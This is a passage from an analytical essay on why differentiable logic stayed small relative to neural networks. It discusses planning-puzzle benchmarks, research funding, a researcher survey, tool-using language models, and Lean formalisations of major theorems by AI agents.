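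Duggan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to plan the games from pictures, and 84% of its plans were optimal while the rest were invalid. Feeding those plans to the hybrid's motor networks might have given a success rate of about 80% on three blocks (0.84 × 0.95), against 95% with the classical planner. The experiment is therefore better evidence for separating planning from movement than for symbolic planning. It also involves no differentiable logic, since no gradient passes through the planner. Marcus welcomes the result in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* but concedes that the hybrid is purpose-built.

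### Apple's puzzles and the replies

The robot's failures were mostly physical. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested the reasoning alone by asking language models to write out the moves. The team, from Apple, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

- Checker Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping
- River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there
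- Blocks World, where the model rearranges stacks of blocks

The researchers made each puzzle larger step by step, collected 25 answers from each model at each size and used a simulator to check every move. They mainly compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with versions that answer directly. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens but could not run code.

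The direct models did as well as or better than the reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored close to zero on large ones. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

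If large models can't carry out a procedure they have been given, logic-based systems still have a use. Critics replied that the experiment didn't measure reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), credited to the AI model Claude Opus and Alex Lawsen, argues that a problem with a long solution isn't necessarily hard, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to choose. In its preliminary test, several models wrote a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although the program would print 32,767 moves. Marcus dismisses the critique as an AI-generated joke full of errors, but that doesn't affect the programming result, which is easy to check.

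Length alone can also cause a sudden collapse in accuracy. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, it completes 8 disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% and 12 disks less than 2%. The model can still apply the method at 12 disks, but it has to make 4,095 moves without an error.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the models they tested failed too early for this explanation. With 8 disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. An error rate of one in 40 would give about a 46% chance of completing the 31 moves for 5 disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that size almost every time. So reliability per move must have fallen as the puzzle grew. The team also ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its word selection, and the collapse still occurred.

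*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such an error. A small Qwen model made 22 correct moves on a 7-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. Every odd-numbered move in the shortest solution moves the smallest disk, so move 23 should have been trivial. The model was no longer tracking the position correctly, and after move 63 of the required 127 it reported the puzzle as finished.

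The critics were right about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the first version of the paper counted the models' answers to these unsolvable puzzles as failures. The revision removes them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues point out that most models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

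*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same steps work for any number of pairs. Five pairs with a boat for three was much harder. On the Tower of Hanoi, the team asked for only a few moves at a time to rule out answer length as the cause of failure, but the model still failed at around 8 disks.

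Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy still dropped abruptly once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%. They interpret a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually. But under the formula they give for compounding errors, accuracy also drops suddenly for a model that follows the right algorithm and makes occasional mistakes.

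Results on Blocks World look better for large models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds on these tasks by working out which blocks are in the way and dealing with them one at a time. The number of thinking tokens it uses grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan, with no sign of the shortened reasoning that the Apple team saw.

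In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) looked more closely at where the errors fall. They gave the models the solution method, banned tools and had an ordinary program request one move at a time, passing on only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors on at most 8% of attempts at any step. Taking the majority answer from three independent tries would correct most of these errors, leaving less than 2% wrong.

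In Checker Jumping, by contrast, most steps were almost free of errors, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. Voting increases errors on such steps. If each vote is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the models look eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of puzzles with 17 pieces on each side, which take 323 moves. Without such help, the accuracy of the models in the Apple study had collapsed on this puzzle at about 24 moves.

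That improvement came partly from newer models and partly from the program around them, which split up the task, stored the position and counted the votes. The puzzles therefore support giving a language model software that computes exactly. The simplest option is to let the model write and run a short program, as commercial coding agents do. Even if one accepts all the Apple results, they don't strengthen the case for differentiable logic, because none of this requires a gradient to pass through the rules.

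### The experiment still missing

None of these studies compares a logic-trained system with a neural network using equal computation, no hand-written rules and several scales. Stein and colleagues varied the size of the prompted models but not of the trained ones, and both kinds of model had the hand-written rules. Duggan and colleagues had the hybrid learn its rules, but they tested it at only one scale and with unequal data.

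A better experiment would start every system from the same pretrained model, so that all of them have had the same pretraining. One version would learn its rules inside a differentiable logic layer, another would learn from the same labels without any logic, and a third would write its own program and run it. Each would get the same total budget, including failed runs, and the researchers would repeat the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 times that budget. Rule templates and limits on proof length would count as human knowledge, so either the logic layer would have to do without them or the other systems would have to get something equivalent.

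The test should include problems larger than those in training and a second task that uses the same symbols differently. A network that had swapped its 0s and 1s would fail the second task.

If the general-methods explanation is right, the logic layer should lead on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. If the obstacle is the logic layer's own inference, the layer should lead on small problems at every budget and lose that lead as the problems grow. If the circumstance explanation is right, a faster and better-tuned logic engine should remove most of any deficit, which researchers could check by running the same experiment with an old engine and a new one.

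Running all of this would be difficult because existing rule learners run out of memory on small problems, but a university group could run a reduced version. Dolphin is fast enough to train on large Pathfinder images, and S4 is a strong neural competitor on the same task. Comparing them at three budgets and several image sizes would show whether Dolphin's accuracy holds up better or worse than S4's as the images grow. The path rule would still be hand-written, so the reduced version could test the computational demands of inference but not whether a system can learn its own rules at scale.

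## Funding, publications and researchers' opinions

A university group could afford to compare Dolphin with S4, but the full experiment would need a large budget. Supporters of neurosymbolic AI say that nearly all the money went to neural networks. Funding records can be used to check that claim, but they are less useful for explaining why differentiable logic stayed small, because low funding can be a result of failure as well as a cause.

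### Marcus's account of hostility

Marcus (2025) makes the complaint most fully in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He argues that leading deep learning researchers, above all Geoffrey Hinton, disparaged symbols for years and drew resources away from hybrid systems, which delayed useful ideas. His main example is Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool from 2023 that lets a language model run Python programs.

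There is good evidence of the hostility. Marcus reports that in 2015 Hinton compared the belief in symbols to the old belief that light needs an "aether" to travel through. He also reports that Hinton told a G7 audience in 2018 that a hybrid system was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. After Marcus published the article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on Twitter, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." LeCun mocked the title too. Marcus repeats both remarks in Fortune (2025), and the journalist Karen Hao also describes Altman's in her book *Empire of AI*. She adds that OpenAI employees made an emoji of Marcus to use as a punchline.

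Marcus has much less evidence that the hostility changed what people built. He says Hinton called investment in classical AI "a disaster", which was advice about funding, but he names no funder that refused a grant or company that cancelled a project as a result. The timing of Code Interpreter also has a simpler explanation. The tool is useful only if the model can write working code, and language models that did this reasonably well first appeared in about 2021.

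Marcus says nobody knows for sure why the industry backed neural networks so heavily, but that the reason may be money. The idea that more spending leads to general intelligence appeals to investors. This is plausible, but it is a different explanation from hostility to symbols, since investors could have preferred scaling even if Hinton had never mentioned symbols.

Google DeepMind does not fit the hostility account well. Marcus praises it for not taking Hinton's view too seriously, yet Hinton worked for Google from 2013 to 2023. Evans and Grefenstette were at DeepMind when they built their rule-learning system, so one of the richest AI laboratories in the world was working on differentiable logic by 2017. DeepMind could have paid for a much larger version. The system's heavy memory use may explain why it did not, though a change of priorities could also explain it.

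### Who had the money

Kautz, who led the division of the US National Science Foundation that funds much academic AI research, said in his lecture that federal funding for basic AI research had been flat for most of twenty years. Broader spending then rose quickly, and Popular Science reports that US agencies spent $1.53 billion on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2021, 2.7 times as much as in 2018. But a flat public budget limits every academic method, including neural networks, so the circumstance explanation has to rely on private funding to explain why one method grew more than the others.

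Private companies came to dominate the field. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with an author from industry rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. The imbalance in computing power is larger. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that industry-only teams trained about 81% of large-scale models in 2022. It attributes the gap largely to limited academic funding, and notes that large computing clusters also need specialist staff. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that by 2023 all ten of the largest models came from industry, and cites research on a "narrowing" of the topics that AI researchers study.

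Neurosymbolic AI had wealthy backers too. IBM and MIT opened a joint laboratory in 2017 with neurosymbolic AI among its themes, and IBM researchers developed Logical Neural Networks. In 2018 DARPA announced its AI Next campaign, aimed partly at systems that can reason and explain their outputs. A later DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, is entirely about hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

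| Funder and purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, joint laboratory with MIT | $240 million | Ten years from 2017 |
| DARPA, AI Next campaign | More than $2 billion | Several years from 2018 |
| US agencies, non-defence AI research and development | $1.53 billion | Fiscal 2021 |
| Microsoft, investment in OpenAI | $1 billion | 2019 |
| Private investors, US AI companies | About $109 billion | 2024 |

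Only part of the IBM and DARPA money went to neurosymbolic work, and a smaller part, if any, to differentiable logic. Even all of IBM's $24 million a year is only about 1/4,500 of US private AI investment in 2024. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, which is more than four years of the laboratory's budget. Private investment also pays for offices, salespeople and data centres that serve customers, so the ratio overstates the gap in research funding, but Marcus is right that the gap is enormous.

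The field had much less funding than work on language models, but it could still make progress, since tens of millions of dollars a year can pay for a good deal of programming. Lobster, the GPU version of Scallop, was a modest project by comparison. It appeared only in 2025, which suggests that few engineers were working on these systems, or that nobody with a budget thought the work worth doing.

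### What the publication counts measure

Colelough and Regli (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, found 957 papers on Google Scholar going back to 1970. Nearly a quarter of them appeared in 2023. The yearly number rose more than fourfold, from 53 in 2020 to 236 in 2023, so researchers were not neglecting the field.

Neurosymbolic research is still tiny, however. Stanford University's AI Index counted about 242,000 AI publications in 2023, roughly a thousand times the neurosymbolic count. That count depends heavily on the method. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) also searched Google Scholar, together with ResearchGate, but included only 55 papers from 2023. Its keywords all spelled "neuro-symbolic" with a hyphen or a space, so it could easily have missed papers that used the single word "neurosymbolic". The numbers are smaller still at the leading conferences. The 43 papers that Sarker and colleagues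 sorted into Kautz's types were all they had found at five top venues since 2011.

Some of the growth is probably due to a change of name. Schmid notes that people have been building hybrid systems since the early 1990s, and describes the recent increase as one in papers "using this label". A researcher who connected a language model to a database in 2023 had good reason to call the result neurosymbolic, though a similar system might have been called a hybrid expert system in 1995. These counts can also omit differentiable logic papers whose titles and abstracts mention only probabilistic logic programming.

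Papers cost little compared with large training runs, so a rising number of papers isn't evidence that anyone had the resources to build a large system. Colelough and Regli began with 1,428 papers from 2020 to 2024, and only 167 passed their screening for relevance to the field and published code. This is one sign that the boom produced many more ideas than working software.

### When money favoured symbols

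Symbolic AI was also well funded for decades. In the 1960s ARPA (now DARPA) gave leading AI researchers millions of dollars with few conditions. *AI winter* (2021) describes a policy of "funding people, not projects", which benefited Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, all of whom worked mainly on symbolic methods. The policy became harder to sustain after 1969, when Congress required the agency to fund research with a definite military purpose.

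In the 1980s companies paid for expert systems, programs built from if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. One of the most successful was XCON, which checked and completed customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $25 million a year. By 1987 it had more than 6,000 rules, and its engineers expected to change about half of them every year as the products changed. A program that covered twice as many products would presumably have needed twice as many changes, so spending more on rules also meant spending more on upkeep.

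Expert systems created a market for Lisp machines, workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The market collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for less money. For a few years, symbolic AI had won the hardware lottery. The machines made programs faster and programmers more productive, but people still had to write as many rules.

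Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest historical test of the circumstance explanation. From 1982 to 1992 the Japanese government steadily funded the project, spending more than $400 million on computers that would run logic programs in parallel. The project developed specialised chips and a logic programming language, and its engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors. But its larger goals, such as computers that could converse and translate, depended on knowledge that faster inference could not supply. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which did not get funding for a second phase.

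Cyc, the common-sense project that Doug Lenat started in 1984, shows what persistence could achieve. Its staff write down common knowledge, such as that daughters are children, that parents love their children and that people smile when they see someone they love. From these, the program can conclude that a mother will smile when she sees her daughter. In 1986 Lenat estimated that a complete system would need about 250,000 rules. Cyc still isn't complete, although according to Scientific American it now holds more than 25 million axioms. That is over a hundred times Lenat's estimate, but the numbers aren't strictly comparable because an axiom can be a simple fact as well as a rule.

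Lenat expected the spending to start paying for itself. A commenter on Marcus's essay who says he worked with Lenat recalls a 1989 prediction that Cyc would be educating itself by 1994. Once the program had enough knowledge to read, each new fact would make the next one easier to learn. Such a method would have improved with investment, but it never worked well enough to replace the staff. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks the aim itself was wrong. She told Nature, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea". Many of the rules have exceptions, such as the rule that people love their children.

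Google's Knowledge Graph, which Cyc helped to inspire, holds more than 500 billion facts, about 20,000 times as many as Cyc has axioms. Most are simple, such as who directed a film, and software can collect them from existing databases. Symbolic knowledge can therefore grow with spending when software collects it. The rules that connect the facts have been much harder to collect this way.

The same commenter argues that this record is enough to explain the turn to neural networks, without assuming prejudice, because symbolic AI had half a century of "huge expenditures" and little to show for it. He admits he is biased, since he once lived in Hinton's house, and XCON alone makes his phrase "zero to show" too harsh. It is also unfair to hold all of this against differentiable logic, whose designers added gradient descent precisely because the older systems learned so little. The 1980s are strong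 evidence about programs with handwritten rules, including most Scallop programs, but poor evidence about systems that learn their rules, which have never had a project like the Fifth Generation.

### The 2025 survey

Advocates of neurosymbolic AI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The survey received 475 responses, 67% from people with a mainly academic affiliation and 19% from corporate researchers (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of the respondents were students, and 53% came from North America.

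In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. On another question, 61.8% put the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques required to reach human-level reasoning at 50% or more. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented these as the views of AI researchers in general. Scientific American wrote that AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough, and that the vast majority said no.

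AAAI asked about scaling up "current AI approaches", which already included programs like AlphaGeometry and language models that could run code. Someone who thought hybrids needed a completely new idea could therefore also answer "very unlikely". The 76% doubted scaling alone, which doesn't mean they favoured symbolic methods.

The 61.8% is weaker than it looks. Only about 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, which is roughly 260 people, and 79% of those said that reasoning was relevant to their own research. The majority therefore consists of about 160 people, or a third of everyone who took part. The published figures also show how they were spread:

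| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| 50% or more, but less than 75% | 37.0% |
| 75% or more | 24.8% |

Nobody's answer fell between 25% and 50%, so the choices were probably in steps of 25 points. If so, most of the majority picked the middle of the scale, which is also a natural choice for someone unsure. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. For example, a language model that calls a solver might do 99% of its arithmetic in the network but get all its proofs from the solver. In the same part of the survey, only 23.7% said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

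The people who ran the survey had their own views on the question. Francesca Rossi, who was AAAI's president and led the study, works at IBM, whose *Beyond big models* quotes her doubts about scaling. The panel also included Kautz and Luc De Raedt, one of the designers of DeepProbLog. This doesn't discredit the answers, but AAAI has long been a venue for research on logic and planning, and a survey at a conference on neural networks might have produced different results.

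Respondents were judging what future systems will need. No question was about why differentiable logic stayed small, so even a perfect sample would reveal little about the reasons. Researchers have relevant experience, such as watching a program run out of memory, but in that case memory measurements are better evidence than their opinions.

### Did money follow results, or results follow money?

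In 2012 the results came before the money. Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered an image recognition contest with a network they had trained on two video game graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. Their error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Google bought their small company the following year. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), which examined 173 notable models, finds that academics still produced most of the leading ones in about 2012 and that industry took over afterwards.

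This early success depended on other people's spending. Video game players had paid for the development of the chips, and a university project had labeled more than a million images. But nobody spent that money because they expected neural networks to succeed, so investors can't have decided the outcome by backing them in advance.

By 2020 funding was both a cause and a result of the success of large models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, a year before GPT-3, and OpenAI could hardly have trained so large a model without that kind of money. GPT-3 and ChatGPT then attracted far more investment. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that the computation used in large AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade. Falling computation prices, the premise of Sutton's essay, would explain only a 32-fold increase if prices halved every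 two years, so the remaining factor of about 9,400 must have come mainly from higher spending.

Researchers had also given investors a reason to spend. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a language model's errors will fall as its size, data and computation increase. Investors could estimate how much better a model ten times larger would be before paying for it. Nobody has published a comparable formula for differentiable logic, which may be because none exists or because the field never had enough money for anyone to measure one.

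A loop of this kind can turn a small lead into an enormous one. Suppose two methods are equally good, but one is 10% ahead by luck. Funders favour the leader so strongly that each round of funding squares the ratio between the two:

1.10 → 1.21 → 1.46 → 2.14 → 4.59 → 21

After five rounds the lucky method is 21 times ahead, although it was never better. The sequence would be the same if the first 10% reflected a real advantage. Today's gap between language models and differentiable logic therefore can't show whether it began with luck or a real advantage, and the useful evidence is from before the gap opened.

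### Comparing early returns

A natural way to compare the two methods is by what each achieved per dollar when both had little funding. There is no clear period for this comparison, because the main differentiable logic systems appeared five years after the 2012 ImageNet contest, when students and companies had already moved to neural networks.

Krizhevsky's graphics cards in 2012 had 3 gigabytes of memory each, while the one that Naik and colleagues used for Dolphin's digit sums had 11. By this rough comparison, the designers of differentiable logic systems were no worse equipped than Krizhevsky. His network, trained on about $1,000 of hardware, won a contest against many other laboratories, while differentiable logic systems did well mainly on small tasks that their own field had chosen. This counts against the circumstance explanation, at least in its simple form, that a shortage of chips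 held the method back.

A defender of the neurosymbolic account could reply that DeepProbLog should be compared with the neural networks of about 1990, not those of 2012. By 2012, researchers had been working on convolutional networks for more than two decades, and much of that work was unfashionable and poorly funded. AAAI similarly told the US government in 2025 that neural networks were once underappreciated, and that public money should therefore support many approaches.

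Early neural networks were small and slow, but they soon had paying customers. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s its successors were reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States. Differentiable logic has had about eight years since DeepProbLog, with far better computers, and has no application of that size. The comparison isn't decisive, since banks happened to have a task that suited neural networks, but it does show that a neglected approach can prove useful on a small budget.

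Grant records could provide better evidence. Proposals that narrowly win funding are usually about as good as those that narrowly miss it, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the money. Researchers could compare neurosymbolic projects just above and just below the funding cutoff, then do the same for neural projects from the same competition. If an extra $1 million produced about as much progress in both fields, that would strongly support the view that circumstances kept differentiable logic small. If it produced broader systems in neural research but only more papers in neurosymbolic research, neglect would be a poor explanation.

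The measure of progress would have to be something like the number of different tasks a system can handle without new rules, because counting papers would reward publishing instead of progress. It would also have to cover several sizes of grant, because a method that gains a lot from its first $100,000 and nothing from the next million looks excellent in a small competition. The bitter lesson predicts this pattern for hand-written rules.

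## Deployed systems that join language models to symbolic tools

The companies that can afford to build large neurosymbolic systems have built several. In each, a language model calls ordinary software, such as a programming-language interpreter, a geometry solver or a proof checker. Researchers call this tool use. These systems show which tasks well-funded engineers chose to have a model learn from data and which they left to exact programs.

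### How a model calls a tool

A language model's only output is text, so it can't run a program itself. A harness, the ordinary software around the model, does that in four steps:

1. The harness sends the model the task and a description of each available tool.
2. The model writes either an answer or a tool call in an agreed format, such as the word "python" followed by some code.
3. The harness recognises the format, checks that its rules permit the call and runs the code.
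4. The harness adds the output to the conversation as more text, and the model continues from there.

The steps repeat until the model replies without a tool call. Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers below 10,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 5. The model might write one line of Python:

```
sum(1 for n in range(1, 10000) if n % 7 == 0 and n % 5 != 0)
```

The harness runs the line and returns 1143, which the model puts into its answer. The model learned in training when to use Python, how to write the code and how to read the result. Programmers wrote the interpreter, the format and the permission rules. This arrangement is roughly Kautz's type 6, a network that calls a solver.

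No gradient passes through the interpreter, because a digit in the code can be a 7 or an 8 but nothing in between, which leaves no derivative to take. As with Kautz's mouse, developers can still train the model by trial and error (reinforcement learning), making the text it wrote in successful attempts more likely. Training treats the tool's output, like the user's question, as part of the situation the model responds to.

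The four-edge example shows how many extra attempts this can take. Suppose a model writes a list of edges, and its chance of including each edge is that edge's probability in the example (0.8 for b-d). An ordinary route-finding program reads the list, and the model receives a reward of 1 if the program finds a route from a to d and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.804, the same probability that the differentiable program computed, and its derivative with respect to the probability of b-d is also the same, 0.63.

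But training has to estimate that derivative from individual attempts. A success with b-d on the list contributes 1/0.8 = 1.25 to the estimate, a success without it contributes -1/0.2 = -5, and a failure contributes nothing. The program finds a route 93% of the time when b-d is on the list and 30% of the time when it isn't, so the average contribution is

0.8 × 0.93 × 1.25 - 0.2 × 0.30 × 5 = 0.63

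The estimate is right on average but very noisy. Reducing its standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 570 attempts, while the differentiable program needs one calculation.

Each attempt takes little computation, because the route-finder works on one definite list, which is one possible world, and never has to add up the probabilities of all the others. Even on a 6 × 6 grid, it finds a route in a tiny fraction of a second. Tool use therefore avoids the exponential computation of exact inference but needs more attempts. A pretrained model that already writes good calls may not need those extra attempts.

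### Olympiad problems with and without a formal engine

AI systems reached a similar level in mathematics with symbolic engines in 2024 and without them in 2025, which is close to a natural experiment.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry proves geometry theorems. Its symbolic engine uses rules of geometry to derive everything that follows from the given facts. If the theorem isn't among the results, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. For example, when the theorem is that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model can suggest the midpoint of the third side. A line from that midpoint to the opposite corner divides the triangle into two triangles whose corresponding sides are equal, and the engine can then finish the proof.

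Trieu Trinh and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2024 that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, close to the average gold medallist. Its symbolic deduction engine solved 14 without the language model, and 18 when hand-written rules chose extra points to add to the figures. The language model chose these points better than the rules did. Trinh's team trained the model on 100 million examples that the engine had generated from random figures, without passing gradients through the engine.

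AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A network suggests the next step, a search tries different continuations, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. The network then trains on completed proofs, much as AlphaZero trained on won games.

AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems from the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a general language model had solved five of that year's six.

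| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | OpenAI's experimental model | Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Problem statements | Formal versions that people translated | Official text | Official text |
| Time | Up to three days for some problems | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Proofs | Checked by formal engines | Natural language | Natural language |
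| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Gold medal threshold | 29 | 35 | 35 |

OpenAI said that its model had no tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its answers. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the answers from Google's model. Google had given its model good solutions to other problems and general advice about Olympiad questions.

The 2025 results show that a formal engine isn't necessary at this level. They can't establish whether removing one helped, because the problems were different and the newer models were stronger. Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had also solved five of the 2025 problems, with proofs in Lean, which suggests that the engine made little difference to the score that year.

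In 2025, the formal engine meant that nobody had to grade the proofs. That matters more in research than in a contest with six questions and a panel of judges, and AI has since moved into research. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that were solved within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models in November 2026. When OpenAI published ten AI-found proofs in August, its repository included versions in Lean (Willison, 2026).

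### Models write the proof and Lean checks it

A theorem in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The claim comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. Here the proof uses an earlier theorem about addition. If a model wrote `Nat.mul_comm` instead, which is about multiplication, Lean would reject the proof and print an error message that the model can use to try again.

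In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents, each a language model working through a harness, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. They proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. The model was general-purpose, and human direction consisted of occasional remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

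A proof of this length depends heavily on the checker. If a model proves each intermediate theorem correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 29,500 are right without a checker is 0.999²⁹⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 7 trillion. When Lean checks them, about 30 fail on the first attempt and the model redoes those. The calculation exaggerates the danger for ordinary mathematics, since experts can repair most small errors, but it shows why a fallible model and an exact checker work so well together.

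Lean can't check whether a theorem's statement means what people think it means, so Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Kevin Buzzard, who leads an Imperial College London project to prove the same theorem in Lean by a more modern route, also compiled the code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he asked an agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, and judged a hidden trick extremely unlikely.

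A month later the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work started from a plan that listed the main milestones and the source papers. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents this plan as an interactive map.

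The checking exposed errors that had remained in the published arguments for decades despite careful human reading. Most were minor, such as typographical errors or missing conditions, but Axiom singled out 34 more serious departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the team had to prove another way.

In both projects, people supplied most of the mathematical ideas. Claude followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, and Buzzard wrote on his blog that the Lean version "adds nothing" to the early literature, as The Next Web reports. Lean's core is as general as a satisfiability solver, but a strict reader of the bitter lesson could object to Mathlib, a large body of human knowledge that volunteers wrote over several years. Still, in 11 days the agents added more than five times as much material as Mathlib contains.

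One part of the case against hand-written rules is the labour of writing them, which held back projects such as Cyc. Language models have now removed most of that labour in mathematics. They may not remove it so easily elsewhere, because no program can confirm that people usually smile when they see someone they love in the way that Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms.

### Was it the model or the platform?

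Claude's early attempts at Fermat's theorem failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on and search plain-language descriptions for theorems they might reuse.

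The Next Web concluded that the platform had made the difference, because the model was the same before and after. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment that complicates this conclusion. In it, 1,000 agents running a stronger model repeated the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them. They had general tools: a command line, a file editor, Lean with Mathlib, the version-control program Git and an ordinary database. The agents decided for themselves how to use the database to claim tasks and share notes.

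| | First proof | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | A third as many |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | A seventh as many |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and a researcher | General database, one lead agent |

The specialised platform was necessary for one model but not for the next, as Sutton would expect. But for the repeat, Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, including 59 intermediate milestones, together with the definitions and 47 lemmas (smaller theorems) from the first proof. Those lemmas are a tiny share of the original 29,500, but they may have been among the hardest. The repeat also used far more agents, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better model.

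Both versions used Lean to check whether the work was correct, but a better model replaced the software that organised the work.

### The dispute over Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, became the most disputed example of tool use after its source code leaked on March 31, 2026. Anthropic had accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the file exposed about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files.

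In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code is neurosymbolic and that this, not scaling, is why it is better. He pointed to print.ts, a 3,167-line "kernel" in Claude Code with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He described it as a large if-then conditional that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised, and said that Anthropic wrote it because a language model alone was too erratic.

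Critics replied that this is ordinary software. Every chatbot has code that checks passwords and handles errors, and a definition that includes such code would make every product with a neural network neurosymbolic. They also pointed out that models had been calling tools for years, so the arrangement was not new in Claude Code.

The descriptions of the leaked file support the critics. According to gentic.news (2026), the function includes code for handling interruptions, rate limits and logins to Amazon's cloud service. It also contains a loop that runs the agent, but *Claude Code Exposed* (bits-bytes-nn, 2026) locates the main agent loop in a different file of 1,729 lines. The file print.ts shares its name with the "print" option, which runs Claude Code without its interactive screen, so many users' sessions may never reach it.

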